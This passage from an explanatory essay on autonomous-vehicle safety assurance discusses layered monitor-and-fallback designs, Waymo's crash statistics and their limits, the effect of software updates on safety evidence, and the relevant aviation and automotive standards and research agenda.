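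The percentages deserve little trust because they depend on the assumptions that failures are independent, which is the mistake described above, and that the system always switches to the backup when it should. Sha chose the formula because it fits his assumptions, and did not derive it from measured failure rates. The backup also keeps only the safety functions running. In the lecture's power steering example, a driver who loses power can still steer mechanically but has to push much harder.

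### Safe use of AI or safe AI

All of this favours gathering the strongest evidence for a small part of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this a general principle in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", by building a system that stays safe when its AI fails rather than trying to prove that the AI will not fail.

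The argument for relying on external checks rather than on the neural network itself has three main parts. First, testing cannot establish very low failure rates, and nobody understands neural networks well enough to make up for that. Second, the danger of an error depends on the application. If a vision network mistakes a truck for sky, theError is a nuisance when it is sorting photos but can be lethal when it is driving a car, so engineers can't work out how reliable the network must be until they know what it is for. Third, engineers already know how to build and assess external checks made from conventional software.

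The approach works best when the check needs no AI. In their longer report (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can locate the aircraft and turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a check possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

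A simple check tends to be crude on ordinary roads. Bloomfield and Rushby report that automatic emergency brakes in current cars are somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but they did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections in tests by the American Automobile Association. A check with better perception would itself need AI.

Their solution borrows the arrangement used in nuclear power stations, where the normal control system runs the plant, a second system steps in if the plant approaches its limits, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest evidence, but the second system makes shutdowns rare. In a car, both the main driving software and the second system could use AI, with a conventional emergency brake behind them. If the main software identified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the brake would detect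 only an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The second system could change lanes before the brake engaged.

They also suggest having several emergency systems, each for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes. On a highway, cameras that look further ahead could slow the vehicle earlier. The vehicle would then have to recognise reliably which conditions apply, which they expect to be fairly easy. The freeway conditions that Waymo had trouble with, such as a lane closed by cones, suggest that it is not always easy.

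The 2025 paper calls aligning opaque AI models "intractable" and tells engineers to stop trying, whereas the report accepts that cars need both better AI and external checks. The report's position is stronger. Dividing the complex channel's failure probability by ten lowers Littlewood and Rushby's bound, pA × pB, as much as dividing the simple channel's probability of imperfection by ten. A more reliable complex channel also causes fewer emergency stops. Where the check cannot recognise a safety-relevant cue, such as an officer's hand signal, safety depends on the AI alone.

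### What Waymo's record shows

A developer with enough cars on the road can also measure safety directly. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 183, or 82 per cent fewer. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an expected 58. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance.

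The comparison could still be unfair to human drivers, and some of the possible biases are open to checking:

- People do not report every crash to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction the reduction would be about 74 per cent.
- Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82 per cent.
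- The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Those 88 crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures do not show which vehicle hit the other, but unexpected stops would tend to cause rear-end crashes.

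An independent study supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined crash reports up to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco.

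Neither study covers freeways, which account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had entered closed freeway lanes. Even if the studies had covered freeways, these incidents would not have changed their figures, because the cars hit nothing. A crash record can therefore miss a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

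The record also provides little evidence about deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of about three over the distance Waymo has driven, but about 5 per cent of the time they would cause none by chance. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes statistically.

### When the software changes

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a more basic objection in Sataua's article. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its record were driven by a system that no longer exists. The objection applies to statistical evidence in general. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*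 (2026) limits its statistical results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in surroundings.

This matters more for rarer failures. If Waymo released new software once a month, each release would drive about 17 million miles, at four million miles a week. At its average rate so far, Waymo would have about 12 injury crashes in that distance, compared with about 65 for human drivers. A release that doubled Waymo's rate would cause about 23, so the company would probably notice within weeks. But Waymo would expect fewer than one crash with serious injuries per release, and it couldn't tell from so few whether a release had made such crashes more common. A fault like the one in Cruise's software, which Cruise expected to cause a serious collision every 10 to 100 million miles, could easily go unnoticed until the next release replaced the faulty software.

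Most updates presumably make the cars safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer over time, even if some repairs are flawed. Engineers can try to extrapolate such a trend, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that these extrapolations are sometimes seriously wrong, even for systems where they usually work well.

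Waymo pools crash data from all its software releases to measure the effect of its service as a whole. It uses a safety case, not this pooled result, to decide whether new software is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The crash record then helps check whether earlier arguments were right.

Layering reduces how much engineers must demonstrate from the driving record. Hobbs and colleagues point out that changing the complex controller does not affect the proof of the monitor. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, engineers must re-estimate the controller's pA after each release, but the monitor's pB stays the same. Establishing a moderate pA, such as 10⁻³, takes far less than a billion hours of driving. This advantage disappears if the update also changes the perception software the monitor depends on.

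How low the rate has to be is a separate question. Reimer thinks robotaxis must become "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said even a tenfold improvement would not be enough. Human drivers cause about 3,200 deaths a year in Germany, and he said 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. Waymo's injury crash rate is between a sixth and a fifth of that of human drivers.

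### What standards and regulators accept

Aviation has long accepted layered arguments. Its guidelines grade software by the harm a failure could cause, with Level A for the most critical. Littlewood and Rushby report that a system can meet Level A with a main channel developed only to Level C, provided that a Level A monitor checks it. But even at Level C, developers are expected to trace the code back to written requirements, and the weights of a neural network are not derived from such requirements.

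The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use a monitor and a fallback to bound the behaviour of functions too complex to verify in the usual way. The first version, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The standard endorses the layered design, but a manufacturer still has to convince the aviation authority that a particular monitor is good enough.

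Aviation authorities have been more cautious about the AI itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes AI that finishes learning before release from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. A machine that adapts in flight, as some learning shields do, is therefore the hardest kind to get approved.

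ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the existing car safety standards, which cover electronic faults and hazards that arise without a fault, to components that use AI. Developers have to argue, with evidence, that errors by these components do not create an unreasonable risk, and keep watching for problems after release. They may use a monitor and a fallback as part of that argument, but the document does not require a layered design.

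The American standard UL 4600 relies heavily on measurements made in service. Developers turn the claims in their safety case into indicators and track how often the cars violate those claims. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car meant to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the safety case is probably wrong, and the developer can discover this before anyone is hurt. Waymo's crash record includes none of its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes, but an indicator that tracked such entries could have recorded them.

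Regulators have less data for comparing companies. American developers must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS considers the present reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

### The Shonan agenda

An October 2026 research agenda, which grew out of a seminar at Shonan in Japan, addresses how to combine these kinds of evidence. Zheng and colleagues, 14 researchers from universities and industry, agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that engineers should assess the whole system instead of the AI model alone. A model's high benchmark score does not show that the car it steers will stay within its limits.

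In the proposed layered system, large AI models would help interpret scenes and draft plans and specifications, but would not control the machine directly. Explicit descriptions of the scene, listing objects and their positions, would connect the AI to conventional software that engineers can test and verify. Tests would supply the monitor's thresholds, and proofs would supply the limits it enforces. Underneath, a Simplex design would guard the machine while it runs. Some companies are instead adopting end-to-end driving networks, which leave fewer places to attach such checks.

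The agenda lists unsolved problems that match the weak points in the calculations above. Engineers need better ways to write specifications, because even a perfect monitor can enforce the wrong condition, as on Flight 903. They need to know how closely a simplified description of a scene matches the real scene, since both layers may rely on that description. They have no agreed method for combining proofs, test results and crash records into one level of confidence. They also need certification that stays valid as the software changes, which Waymo's crash record cannot provide for each new release.
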